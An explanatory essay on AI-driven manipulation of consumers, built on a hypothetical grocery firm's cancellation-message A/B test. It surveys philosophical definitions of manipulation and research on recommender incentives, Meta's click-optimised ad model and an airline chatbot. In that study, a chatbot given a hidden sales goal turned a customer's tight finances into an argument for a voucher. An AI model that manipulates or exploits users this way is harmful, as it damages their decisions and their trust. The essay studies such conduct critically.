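# Where optimisation ends and manipulation begins in AI used on consumers

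## What optimisation, personalisation, surveillance and persuasion mean

Optimisation is the search for the action that scores highest on a chosen measure. Businesses have always done some of it by trial and error, and they now use artificial intelligence (AI) for much of it. In the Rathenau Instituut's *What does manipulative AI mean for consumers?*, Dries Cuijpers, who works for the Dutch consumer regulator, lists where shoppers meet AI: marketing, website content, customer-service chatbots, delivery times and perhaps prices. Hardly anyone objects to AI choosing a delivery time. The other uses have all drawn complaints that companies use AI to manipulate their customers, and people who have thought hard about it disagree on when those complaints are fair.

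A narrow AI system is restricted to one task or domain, such as route planning. A consumer-facing system produces outputs that reach people as buyers or users and can affect what they choose. A recommender system, which selects and orders the items each user sees in a shop or video app, is both narrow and consumer-facing.

### Keeping what scores best

Every optimising system has an objective, the measure that its makers build or train it to raise, such as minutes saved or sales. Many apps use engagement, which is how much people use the service, measured in clicks, replies, return visits or minutes spent. An objective has to be something a computer can count, so it is often a stand-in for what the company wants.

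The simplest way to improve a measure is to try two versions and keep the better one, which companies do with A/B tests. *SEAByTE* (2022), a paper on software for automating such tests, describes how a company assigns users at random to version A or version B and compares the two groups on a measure agreed beforehand. Because assignment is random, a difference between large groups most likely comes from the version itself. The better version becomes the standard, and the company tests the next one against it. *Assign Experiment Variants at Scale in Online Controlled Experiments* (Li, Jamkhande and colleagues, 2022) reports that technology companies run hundreds or even thousands of these tests at once, each with millions of users.

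A hypothetical grocery-delivery firm tries two routes to the same district. One takes 31 minutes and the other 27, so the firm keeps the second. The choice needs no further scrutiny unless the faster route has a drawback that nobody measured, such as a dangerous junction.

The firm then applies the same procedure to customers who have pressed "cancel". It shows 1,000 of them a plain message with the date their membership ends, and another 1,000 an alarming message warning that people who leave may not get a delivery slot when they need it most. Fifty customers stay after seeing the plain message and 90 after seeing the alarming one. Chance would produce a gap that wide less than once in a thousand tests, so the firm can be confident that the wording made the difference. It keeps the alarming message under the same rule it used to keep the 27-minute route.

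The firm cannot tell from the score why the extra 40 stayed. Some may have forgotten that slots run short in December and been glad of the reminder. Others may have been frightened by a risk that hardly applied to them. The firm could find out, for instance by asking them a month later whether they were pleased to have stayed, but the test does not require it to. A customer who stayed out of fear adds as much to the score as one who stayed for a good reason.

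Credit Karma is an American company that lets people monitor their credit scores and recommends credit cards to them. The Federal Trade Commission, or FTC (2022), the American consumer-protection agency, alleged that the company's own A/B tests had shown more people clicking on offers marked "preapproved" than on offers that gave them "excellent" odds of approval. According to the complaint, Credit Karma told many consumers that they had pre-approval when they did not, and for many offers almost a third of applicants were refused. If the allegation is right, some of the extra clicks came from people who believed something false. The agency's order required the company to pay $3 million. The FTC called the practice a dark pattern, meaning an interface design that pushes users into choices they would not otherwise make.

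In an ordinary A/B test, somebody still has to write the two versions, but newer methods automate the writing too. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a language model called AdLlama to write advertisements. Meta took pairs of past advertisements that differed only in wording and marked the one with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) as better. It used these pairs to train a second model to score new text. AdLlama then generated text and was adjusted towards whatever scored well, a technique known as reinforcement learning. The training objective was the predicted score, minus penalties for length and for drifting too far from the original model, and it included no measure of whether readers were glad they had clicked.

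In a ten-week trial with 34,849 American advertisers in early 2024, advertisers with AdLlama had click-through rates 6.7 per cent higher than those with a model trained only to imitate good advertisements. This is not evidence of manipulation, since the new text may simply have been clearer. But it does show the stand-in problem in a large business. Meta's researchers say that purchases are the true goal, but that they used clicks instead because purchases are too rare to give a steady signal.

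### What changes when the target is a person

The firm in the example followed the same rule in both tests, but the first changed a van's route and the second changed a customer's decision. The customer had her own interests, including a budget, a reason for leaving and perhaps a better offer elsewhere. Her interests may coincide with the firm's, but the test does not depend on whether they do. Retention can also rise precisely because customers have misunderstood something, whereas the four minutes saved on the van's route did not depend on anyone's misunderstanding.

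In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) treat people as part of the environment that an AI system acts on to achieve its objective. The system has an incentive to change what people believe, want or do whenever that would raise its score in training. For example, a recommender system trained to maximise engagement could score well by steering viewers into a very long video series that they keep watching because of the hours they have already spent on it. The paper adds that an incentive does not prove that a system acts on it. It also notes that influence alone cannot be the objection, since software that chooses the order of a pupil's maths exercises is meant to change what the pupil believes.

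A chatbot can pursue a company's objective while talking directly with a customer. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) notes that the model answering a shopper's question also chooses which products to highlight and how to describe them. Customers also tell chatbots things they wouldn't type into a search box. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an airline assistant with a customer who asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund and mentions that money is extremely tight. With no sales goal, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When given a hidden instruction to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

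That customer is a vulnerable consumer, a person whom a trait or a passing circumstance makes easier to exploit. Many people are vulnerable in this sense only briefly. By the researchers' test, the assistant exploits her when it uses what she disclosed as a reason or a pressure to take the option the airline prefers. Arguing for the voucher on its merits is ordinary sales work, and there is nothing wrong with sympathising with her situation or explaining the costs.

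### Gathering, inferring, acting and persuading

Public argument about AI and consumers tends to run four activities together.

Surveillance is the continuous collection of data about people's behaviour, often beyond what the service needs. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to infer a person's traits, situation or likely behaviour. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) defines it similarly. Personalisation means changing content, offers or prices to fit what a company knows or infers about one person. It includes personalised pricing, which is charging people different prices for the same thing based on data about them. Persuasion is any attempt to use communication to change what someone believes or does.

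Optimisation, personalisation, surveillance and persuasion can each occur without the others. A speed camera monitors a road all day, and a single reading can lead to a fine without anyone profiling the driver. This example comes from the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) of the Article 29 Working Party, a body of European data protection authorities. The guidelines add that it would become profiling if the driver's habits were monitored over time and the fine set accordingly. They also describe a data broker who compiles records from public and private sources, sorts people into segments by their interests and sells the result. The broker may never show an offer to the people it profiles, or communicate with them at all. A customer who ticks "vegetarian" and then sees no meat has a personalised shop, though nobody has watched her, inferred anything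 or tried to change her mind. A billboard is meant to persuade every driver who passes, using the same words for all of them and no data about any of them.

The invented cancellation test is similar to the billboard. The firm picked its 1,000 recipients at random and knew nothing relevant about them except that they wanted to leave, so any fault in the alarming message does not depend on surveillance or profiling.

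Data allow a company to choose whom to alarm, about what and when. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) argues that constant digital surveillance keeps people's weak points exposed. It cites a 2017 newspaper report that, according to internal Facebook documents, the company could work out from posts and activity when teenagers felt stressed, anxious or like a failure. Facebook said that it had never used this to target advertisements. Had it done so, it would have combined optimisation, personalisation, surveillance and persuasion in one process. Cuijpers contrasts this with older selling, in which an average shop owner could never have collected and used so much information about a customer or reached so many customers at once.

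### Persuasion, deception, coercion and manipulation

Philosophers usually approach manipulation through related concepts. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025) lists these as rational persuasion, deception and coercion. The example of the departing grocery customer can illustrate all of them.

Rational persuasion offers reasons that the person can weigh. The firm tells her, truthfully, that membership saved her £60 in delivery charges last year, and leaves the decision to her. Deception aims to create a false belief, as when the firm tells her that she can never rejoin, although she can. Coercion changes her options rather than her beliefs, leaving only one that she could reasonably accept. The firm would be coercing her if it threatened to keep the £200 of credit in her account unless she stayed. She would understand the situation and would probably give in, which would be sensible.

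Manipulation is objectionable influence that differs from both force and honest argument. The alarming message might contain no false statement and remove no options, yet still work by making a small risk feel large. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone misleads a friend with the truth by telling him about real recent plane crashes to keep him off a plane.

These categories overlap more than their definitions suggest. Carroll and colleagues and Susser and colleagues both treat deception as one kind of manipulation, so the lie about rejoining would count as both. They treat coercion as separate because it leaves the victim's capacity to decide intact. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes that people commonly call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative, even though the target can see exactly what is happening and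 need not believe anything false. Some philosophers therefore also count pressure that falls short of coercion as manipulation.

Definitions of "persuasion" also vary. Susser and colleagues use the word only for rational persuasion. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses it for both rational persuasion and manipulation, which is more convenient because real messages mix the two. The paper's example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and, in the same conversation, shames the client about his body.

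### Three biases that commerce uses

A cognitive bias is a consistent way that human judgment departs from sound reasoning. Biases come largely from mental shortcuts that usually work well enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90 per cent survive it than when they hear that 10 per cent die, although the two figures mean the same thing. Sellers routinely use three other biases.

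Scarcity is the added appeal of an item that seems to be running out. "Only two left" makes the item look more desirable and rushes the buyer before she has considered whether she wants it. An accurate stock count is still useful to someone who has already decided to buy. A countdown clock that restarts whenever the page reloads is deceptive because the deadline is false.

A default is the option that applies if the person does nothing. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found that defaults shifted choices by 0.68 standard deviations on average, a considerable effect by the usual conventions. The effect varied widely, and in two studies the default shifted choices away from the default option. Governments use defaults to raise the number of organ donors. The grocery firm could use one by pre-selecting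 "pause for a month" on its cancellation page, so that a customer who rushes through the page is paying again in five weeks.

Loss aversion is the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, gathered 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average of 1.955, which means that losing £10 feels about as bad as gaining £20 feels good. People differ widely, and some show no loss aversion. Even so, a company is likely to keep more customers by telling them "you will lose your member prices" than by telling them "standard prices will apply", though the bill is the same either way.

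A firm can exploit loss aversion without any of its staff having heard of it. If a message that plays on the fear of loss retains more people, an A/B test will identify it, and staff can adopt it on the basis of that result.

### Four places to draw the line

There are four competing views on how to judge a case like the alarming message. The first is that influence becomes manipulation when it hides how it works or exploits weaknesses in the customer's judgment. The second is that manipulation depends on what the system is built to achieve, so the trouble would begin with the firm's decision to score messages on retention alone. The third is that it depends on harm, so the answer would turn on whether the 40 customers ended up worse off for staying. The fourth is that the existing rules against deception are enough, so the firm may send the message as long as it isn't misleading.

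## The view that manipulation hides itself or exploits weaknesses in judgment

Suppose the customer in the grocery example stayed because the message frightened her. On the view that manipulation lies in how an influence works, whether the firm manipulated her depends on what the message did to her thinking, not on the firm's purpose or her finances a month later. Many writers treat concealment and the exploitation of weaknesses as one criterion, but the two can lead to different conclusions, as they do for the alarming message.

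### Influence the target cannot see

Susser and colleagues define online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weak points in their decision-making. Only the covertness is strictly necessary. Manipulators exploit weak points to make the hidden influence work, and targeting a particular person's weak points makes it more likely to succeed. The manipulator must also intend to hide the influence, so manipulation can't be accidental.

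People never know everything that affects their decisions, so an influence can't count as covert just because they don't fully understand it. A smoker who sees a frightening picture on a cigarette packet may know nothing about the psychology of disgust, but the influence is open because she can guess who put the picture there and roughly what they hope it will do. It would be hidden if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to require the pictures, hoping that smokers would turn to drink, because her guess would then be reasonable but false.

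By this standard, some practices that people complain about are not manipulation. Uber notified drivers who tried to log off that demand was high or that they were $10 short of earning $330. The target was arbitrary, and the message played on people's attachment to goals. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum still did not consider this manipulation, because the drivers could see what the company was doing and the company had not tailored the message much to individuals. They would have worried if Uber had secretly matched the targets to a driver's bills. They did object to Uber's maps, which blended current and predicted demand and so misled drivers about what they could earn.

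Manipulation is easy to hide online because a website can show each visitor something different, and no visitor can see what the others were shown. People also stop noticing the technology itself, much as people who wear glasses forget they have them on.

### Why the wrong would be to autonomy

On this view, autonomy is the capacity to make one's own choices for reasons one could stand behind. A person can have it without constant reflection, as long as she could give a rough account of why she acted if she stopped to think.

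They argue that when someone knows another person is trying to influence her, she can take that into account, perhaps by discounting what he tells her or resisting it. If she doesn't know, she can't do this, and her own explanation of her choice will leave out the part somebody else's plan played in causing it. Even a victim of coercion is better placed in this one respect, since she knows exactly why she gave in.

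A woman loves martinis but ought not to drink. In one version of the example, her friends parade martinis in front of her and she gives in. In the other, her friends know that she worries about her weight, so they secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol, and she stays sober. For Susser and colleagues, only the friends who posted the articles manipulated her, although they did her good. This is why Susser and colleagues treat the loss of autonomy as a deeper harm than any loss of money. Their view also implies that a company can manipulate a customer into buying something she would have bought anyway.

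Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, deny that manipulation automatically reduces autonomy. In their view, a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology reduces autonomy must provide evidence. If autonomy means the general ability to run one's life, they are surely right, since one misleading banner barely affects that ability. It is harder to dismiss the narrower claim that a particular decision was not wholly the customer's own.

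### Reflection cut short and minds led astray

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, is known for his work with the economist Richard Thaler on nudges, which steer people through how a choice is presented, without removing options or changing their costs much. He does not think manipulation has to be hidden. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation.

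The phrase "to the extent" in Sunstein's definition makes manipulation a matter of degree. Subliminal advertising is clearly manipulative, a road sign warning of deer clearly is not, and Sunstein puts a website redesigned to draw customers to the most expensive products somewhere in between. He includes the word "sufficiently" because much harmless influence, such as a friend describing a plan in a cheerful voice, involves little reflection. Somebody therefore has to decide how much reflection is enough. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum object that this is a value judgment, which the definition leaves open. Sunstein agrees that it does and thinks this is proper.

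Two of Sunstein's examples come close to the grocery firm's message. In one, officials tell people that their risk of dying from heart disease will triple unless they change their behaviour, when it would rise from one in 100,000 to three in 100,000. The statement is true, but Sunstein counts it as mildly manipulative because "triple" alarms people in a way that the underlying numbers would not. In the other, American banks wanted customers to sign up for costly overdraft programmes after a change in the rules, and some used the words "Don't lose your ATM and Debit Card Overdraft Protection". Sunstein thinks it reasonable to say that these banks manipulated their customers to the customers' detriment. He does not object to every appeal to loss aversion, because a government campaign that tells households how much money they lose by wasting energy probably leaves them able to weigh the matter.

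Sunstein said in the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026) that AI, algorithms and social media bring a particular capacity to manipulate people into giving up their money and hours of their time.

The philosopher Robert Noggle offers a more definite test. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) calls his account the most significant of recent efforts to clarify the concept. Noggle holds that mental states can go right or wrong. A belief should be true, a desire should be for something the person has reason to want, and an emotion should suit the situation. Manipulating someone means trying to make one of these states go wrong, as when a liar tries to instil a false belief or a scaremonger an unwarranted fear. The influencer's own view of what is right sets the standard, so a nervous father who passes on a fear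 he sincerely thinks justified is not a manipulator, even if he is wrong about the danger.

Noggle first described manipulation as trickery. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, notes that Noggle later widened the account to any intention to induce a mistake, mainly to cover pressure as well as tricks. The account is useful in commercial cases because it focuses on something that can often be checked. For example, one can judge a warning by comparing the size of the danger with the fear it was meant to produce.

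### Definitions for generative AI

Philosophers can leave borderline cases undecided, but a company that wants to test a chatbot needs a definition it can apply to text. El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind or elsewhere in Google, wrote such definitions for generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound.

Both definitions cover outputs that are likely to shape, reinforce or change what a user does, believes or prefers. An output is rationally persuasive if it does this by giving the user relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it does this by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage the autonomy, quality or integrity of the user's decision-making.

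These definitions don't require anyone to have intended the influence, or the influence to have succeeded. Leaving out intent suits software, whose intentions are obscure at best. The definitions also don't require the influence to be hidden, even though Susser co-wrote the paper and it quotes his earlier definition.

The researchers focus on what they call process harm, the damage that manipulation does to a person's decision-making whatever she chooses. Outcomes are harder to predict. A chatbot that persuades people to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is underweight. Honest argument can also lead to harm, as when someone follows good advice to cook a child a nutritious meal, not knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

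They then list six mechanisms of persuasion and rank them by the risk of process harm.

| Mechanism | Examples | Risk of process harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Posing as a human or an expert | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Exaggerating dangers, inducing guilt, warning that friends would disapprove | Higher |
| Anthropomorphism (seeming human) | Referring to itself as "I", simulating emotion | Intermediate |
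| Trust and rapport | Flattery, mirroring the user, agreeing with whatever the user thinks | Intermediate |
| Alteration of the choice environment | Defaults, decoy options, leaving out relevant facts | Intermediate |
| Personalisation | Remembering the user, adapting to views or personality | Lower |

The researchers admit that the ranking is "not an exact science". Personalisation comes last because fitting an argument to the listener is part of arguing well. For example, it is reasonable to tell someone in a hurry that the train is faster than the car. But personalisation can make the other mechanisms more effective, since exaggerating a danger is more likely to sway an anxious user. Friendliness ranks higher because an AI system that seems to care about the user may be giving a false impression.

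The paper also suggests that language models could use these definitions to detect manipulation in text. Klenk doubts that the words alone are enough. "You promised to give it to me" may be a guilt trip or a fair reminder, and a reader cannot tell which from the sentence. Similarly, nobody can judge a warning about delivery slots without knowing how often the slots run out.

### Manipulation in plain view

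Covertness is an appealing criterion because it separates manipulation from honest argument and from threats, both of which are normally open. But Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that the criterion is mistaken and collects cases in which people manipulate others without hiding anything.

In one of them, from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is too dangerous and tells her repeatedly that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes. She can see that he is trying to make her feel guilty, and she cancels. In another, an employee openly tempts a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic, hoping that a relapse will cost her a promotion. In Klenk's own online example, Zaire works in online marketing and knows exactly why she keeps seeing advertisements for baby products as she approaches 30. She had no plans to have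 children and tries to ignore the advertisements, but she begins to have doubts.

Klenk's later paper adds the example of a subscription that is easy to start and exhausting to cancel, which designers call a roach motel. Customers caught in one usually know what is happening.

Klenk also has an argument that does not rely on anyone's reaction to examples. A car salesman might appeal to a buyer's pride by asking what her colleagues will think when they see the car. If manipulation must be hidden, he has manipulated her only if she fails to notice, which depends on how alert she is, or on luck. Klenk thinks this puts responsibility in the wrong place. It would also encourage governments to train consumers to spot tricks when they should be restraining the people who use them.

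Defenders of the covertness view have a fair answer to that argument. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum hold that manipulation succeeds only when the target is unaware of it, but they also assess manipulative practices, which they define as strategies that a reasonable person would expect to result in manipulation. A salesman whose trick fails has still used a manipulative practice, and a regulator can act against him without asking whether a particular buyer saw through it.

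The guilt trip is more difficult for them, because the father conceals nothing. They answer that open pressure is always either coercion or persuasion by bad reasons. If Janice could not resist the pressure, her father coerced her. If she could have resisted and didn't, bad reasons persuaded her, and the decision was still hers. This is consistent, but it is hard to accept for the alcoholic's colleague. Calling her relapse a choice made for bad reasons ignores the colleague's deliberate part in supplying those reasons. The answer would also excuse much selling, since shoppers generally know that a shop wants their money.

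Klenk admits that giving up covertness also creates a problem, because manipulation then needs some other feature to distinguish it from coercion. His own proposal, that manipulators don't care whether their methods show people any reasons, belongs with the view about what a system is built to achieve.

### Advertisements, defaults and encouragement

The other criterion, exploiting a weakness in judgment, easily covers guilt trips and roach motels. But it may cover too much, since almost any effective message uses some mental shortcut.

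A car advertisement showing an attractive couple stepping out of the vehicle on their way to a glamorous party contains no false statements and almost no information. Sunstein accepts that much advertising of this kind is probably manipulative by his definition, but he thinks it mostly tolerable because everyone knows what advertisements are for and the harm is usually small. He objects more when the manipulator is acting out of self-interest and when the attempt actually bypasses deliberation. Since sellers nearly always act out of self-interest, the strength of his objection in commerce depends mostly on whether the attempt bypasses deliberation.

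In a commentary on Sunstein's paper, Barnhill (2016) questions whether reflection is the right thing to measure. Some reactions, such as immediately liking a food, are properly automatic, and Sunstein grants that someone might manipulate those too. His definition may therefore miss some manipulation, as well as including a good deal of harmless advertising.

The other accounts classify advertising differently. For Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, the clearest case of manipulative advertising is native advertising, which imitates the articles or posts around it, because readers judge it as news when it is a sales pitch. On Noggle's account, an advertisement would be manipulative only if the advertiser means to create a mistaken belief or a misplaced desire. A cheerful tune that makes a soft drink seem fun would probably not be manipulative, but an advertisement designed to convince lonely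 people that a car will bring them friends would be.

Defaults raise what philosophers call the nudge objection. Many governments and employers enrol workers in a pension automatically and let them leave if they wish. This works partly because people put off making changes, which is a clear weakness of judgment. If exploiting such a weakness is always manipulation, then automatic enrolment, one of the more popular policies to come out of behavioural research, is manipulation.

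Sunstein replies that some default has to apply. Workers who must sign up for a pension also tend to keep the default, so inertia affects enrolment whichever rule the employer picks. He sees no manipulation as long as nobody hides anything and leaving is easy, and he points out that people do reject defaults they dislike. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reach a similar conclusion about most of the nudges that Thaler and Sunstein recommend, because those nudges are open and help people to overcome a weakness.

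The reply works for pensions, but it is much weaker if the grocery firm pre-selects "pause for a month" on its cancellation page. A customer who has pressed "cancel" has already said what she wants, so the page doesn't need a default. The firm would be adding one in the hope that she overlooks it.

The fitness coach is a harder case. El-Sayed and colleagues class shaming a client's body as manipulative, and few people would disagree. But a coach who only says, "Think of the progress you'd lose if you stopped now," is also appealing to a bias, loss aversion, and many clients pay coaches to motivate them this way.

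There are two good reasons to excuse the coach. The first is consent. Sunstein imagines an alcoholic who asks his wife to keep him sober by any technique, including manipulation, and concludes that such consent justifies it. The second is that an emotion can be a sound response to the facts. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that good reasoning takes relevant feelings into account, and they count using a bias as manipulation only when it is likely to damage the person's decision-making. If the client really has made progress and would lose it, the coach has reminded her of something that matters to her.

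Neither reason is available to every business. People hire a coach to push them, but they don't join a grocery service to be frightened into staying, so the service has to rely on the claim that its warning fits the facts.

### The two cancellation messages

The plain message hides nothing and exploits no weakness, so it is acceptable on either criterion.

The alarming message is probably acceptable too if manipulation has to be hidden. The customer knows who sent it and can guess why, and the firm did not tailor it to her. The message resembles the Uber notifications, which Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum did not count as manipulation. That would change if the firm worked out which customers were ill or housebound and sent the warning only to them, without telling them why they received it.

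A stricter reader might say that something is hidden even in the untargeted version. Customers tend to assume that a firm has some grounds for warning them of a danger. If the firm knows that non-members almost always get a slot, it is exploiting that assumption, and its influence is covert in the same sense as the bribed officials' cigarette warnings. This is a good argument, but it depends on what the firm knows about its slots and doesn't apply where shortages are common.

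Whether the message exploits a weakness in judgment also depends on how often slots run out. If they seldom do, the message makes a small risk feel large, as the "triple" warning did, and much like the banks' "Don't lose". El-Sayed and colleagues would class it as fearmongering, which they define as exaggerating or inventing dangers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a similar tactic among its examples of manipulation, inducing an emotion that makes an option seem more appropriate than it really is. If slots do run out every December, a customer who depends on deliveries has good reason to be concerned, and the same words may help her decide well.

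Noggle's account requires someone to have intended the customer's mistake. An employee who wrote the message to exaggerate the danger would meet this requirement. But the firm may have let software write several versions and keep the one that retained the most customers. Klenk raises this problem for automated A/B tests, where a manipulative design can win even though the person running the test wanted only more sales. The definitions of El-Sayed and colleagues avoid the problem because they depend on what an output is likely to do to the person who reads it.

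The firm could remove most of the doubt by stating in the message how many non-members failed to get a slot last December. Told that it was one in fifty, for example, a customer could decide for herself whether membership was worth the fee.

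## The view that the line depends on what the system is built to achieve

When software writes the grocery firm's cancellation messages and keeps whichever one retains the most customers, perhaps nobody at the firm meant to frighten anyone, but somebody decided to measure only retention. On the view that a system's purpose determines whether it manipulates, that decision makes the influence manipulative, whether or not customers can see through the message.

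### Chosen because it works

Klenk defines manipulation by indifference rather than covertness. A manipulator, by his definition, tries to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method used shows that person any reasons they may have for it. Manipulators would have used the same method even if it had shown none, though they need not consciously think this. Klenk first called this attitude carelessness, but later changed the word because manipulators often plan with great care and are indifferent only to whether they reveal their target's reasons.

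Because the definition concerns the method, someone can manipulate a person while believing that the person has good reasons to comply. Klenk's car salesman may sincerely think that the buyer needs the car, but he appeals to her pride because that works. Klenk also counts it as manipulation when parents use whatever gets a small child to obey, and when officials design nudges for their effectiveness. He treats manipulation as a morally neutral term and suspects that it is often permissible, especially with young children.

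Unlike Sunstein's, the definition also does not require reflection. A passenger who shouts at a driver about to crash gives him no time to deliberate, but does show him the reason to brake.

The philosopher Moti Gorin gives a harder example, in which a politician offers voters sound arguments only because she has worked out that sound arguments will win the election. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, holds that she is still acting manipulatively, since she cares only about whether her tactics work. This seems harsh, given that her speech left its audience better informed. It is more convincing as a judgment about how far voters can rely on her, because she would drop the arguments as soon as something else worked better.

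### Software without intentions

One way to account for unintended manipulation is to count disregard, as well as intent, by the people behind the software. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) counts targeted influence as manipulative if the influencer either intended part of it to stay hidden or disregarded the fact that it would. An advertiser who never considered whether customers understood the targeting could meet that condition.

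Klenk goes further and replaces intention with function. The function of a subscription that is exhausting to cancel is to keep people paying, and this function explains the design whatever the designer intended. Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, said in 2017 that the people building it had asked how to consume as much of users' time and attention as possible. Klenk thinks that even such a frank admission has only a tenuous connection with what happens to a particular user. The design's function is easier to establish.

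Klenk applies this to YouTube's "watch next" feature, which he describes as optimising for a goal without constraints on how it gets there. Nothing in the procedure checks whether an extremist video gives the viewer a reason to watch it. He thinks anyone who sets a recommender system to hold attention in this way uses it manipulatively, and that one might also say the system itself functions manipulatively.

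In early 2024, Klenk expected companies to eventually tune generative AI in the same way, for example to increase sales through a customer-service chatbot. Meta was already testing AdLlama at about that time. A model trained to get clicks seems to meet Klenk's definition of manipulation, even if its text is clear.

### Four things to look for in a system

Carroll and colleagues asked how to detect manipulation that a system's designers did not intend. They found that existing definitions of manipulation draw on four ideas, which they call axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

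Engineers can look for incentives to change people by drawing a causal influence diagram. The diagram shows the system's decisions, the things they affect, and the score, with arrows from causes to effects. An incentive to influence someone exists if a path runs from a decision to the score through that person's beliefs, feelings or behaviour. For the grocery firm, arrows would run from the message to the customer's fear, from her fear to her staying, and from her staying to the score. A diagram of the van's route would have no path through a customer's mind.

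Systems that add up their score over a long period have more ways to raise it by manipulating users. A recommender system can't get anyone addicted with one video, but it might do so over many. Engineers also have to examine more than the objective, because a language model can learn manipulative behaviour from its training text.

Incentives still make a poor definition of manipulation. A system may have an incentive to manipulate and never act on it, and one with random settings could, though this is very unlikely, manipulate someone without any incentive. The diagrams also require engineers to separate a person's beliefs from her preferences, which is hard even when talking with her.

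Intent would distinguish systems that reliably act on an incentive from those that manipulate by accident. Carroll and colleagues use the word in a thin sense, for a system that behaves as if it were planning how its actions will affect its objective. One proposed test is whether the system had other options, could detect the result, foresaw that its action would cause that result, and stood to gain. Another is to change how an action affects people and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence. If customers stopped reacting to warnings about slots and the firm's software switched to warnings about prices, that would be some evidence of intent.

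Researchers do not agree on how to measure intent, and many tests for it need access to the system's internal picture of the world, which is hard to extract from a language model. But a definition without intent covers too much. For example, learning systems try things at random to see what scores well, and a single harmful message sent this way looks more like an accident than manipulation.

To test for covertness, researchers could ask people whether they know how a system is trying to change them, but people can be wrong about this, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. Researchers could instead measure how well users understand the system, for instance by testing whether users can predict what it will do. It is hard to define how much ignorance makes influence covert, since users may not know how the system makes decisions, how its makers trained it or even that it is there.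 Carroll and colleagues, unlike Klenk, think some covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, since they class open influence as either persuasion or coercion, much as Susser and colleagues do.

To measure harm, researchers have to compare how a person fared with how she would have fared without the system. Her earlier self is a bad comparison, because people change anyway, often for the better. To estimate how she would have changed without a recommender system, researchers have to choose an alternative, such as randomly ordered content, a competitor's app or no app at all. Someone also has to decide which changes are bad, which is bound to be contentious for political opinions. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users directly, for example how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and later whether they approve of how they have changed, although the company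 asking would often have an interest in the answer.

They therefore don't settle on a definition, but they think incentives matter under any definition. They expect training incentives to cause a significant part of the manipulation that systems learn. Designers can change those incentives, for example by penalising influence heavily, limiting what the system can do to people, or training it as if its outputs had no effect on, say, a user's mood. This is a good argument for examining objectives early, but it doesn't show that a bad objective is already manipulation.

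*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) includes incentives in its definition of manipulation. The definition requires the person's response to benefit the system. This condition is meant to cover manipulation that the system's objective systematically rewards and to exclude manipulation that happens by error.

### Whether every seller is a manipulator

Companies usually choose sales messages because they sell. If choosing a message for that reason is enough to make it manipulative, the grocery firm is manipulating its customers whichever message wins. Suppose the plain message had retained more people and the firm had kept it for that reason alone. The firm would then be in the politician's position, manipulating its customers by telling them the date their membership ends.

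Klenk can answer that he is not condemning the firm, since his term is neutral. But a company or regulator needs to know what separates the wrongful cases from the others, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this kind of answer leaves that question open.

Klenk suggests a more useful way to apply the account, which is to work out what a system would have produced if its aim had been to show this particular user her reasons, and compare that with what it did produce. A difference would indicate indifference. The plain message would probably pass, as would the politician's speech. The alarming message would fail if slots rarely run out, because nobody trying to inform the customer would have written it. The comparison picks out fewer cases than the definition, and better ones for commerce, because it finds indifference only where that indifference has changed what the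 customer hears.

The airline experiment by Jiang, Li and colleagues came close to such a comparison, because it tested the assistant both with and without a sales goal.

Some sellers are only partly indifferent to how they persuade customers. A firm might discard every draft that misleads or leaves out an important fact, then test the remaining drafts to see which retains the most customers. Klenk sometimes describes manipulators as completely indifferent to how they reach their goal, and this firm would not fit that description. Elsewhere he asks whether revealing reasons played a decisive role in the choice of message, and the firm might fail that test. The first reading is better because the second would give firms little credit for screening out bad messages.

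The same worry is stronger for language models. A model that predicts the next word is not designed to reveal reasons to anyone. Klenk compares its output to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech produced without regard for whether it is true. He admits that generative AI might then be manipulative by nature, and that this conclusion would be unhelpful because it would erase the boundary between legitimate and illegitimate uses.

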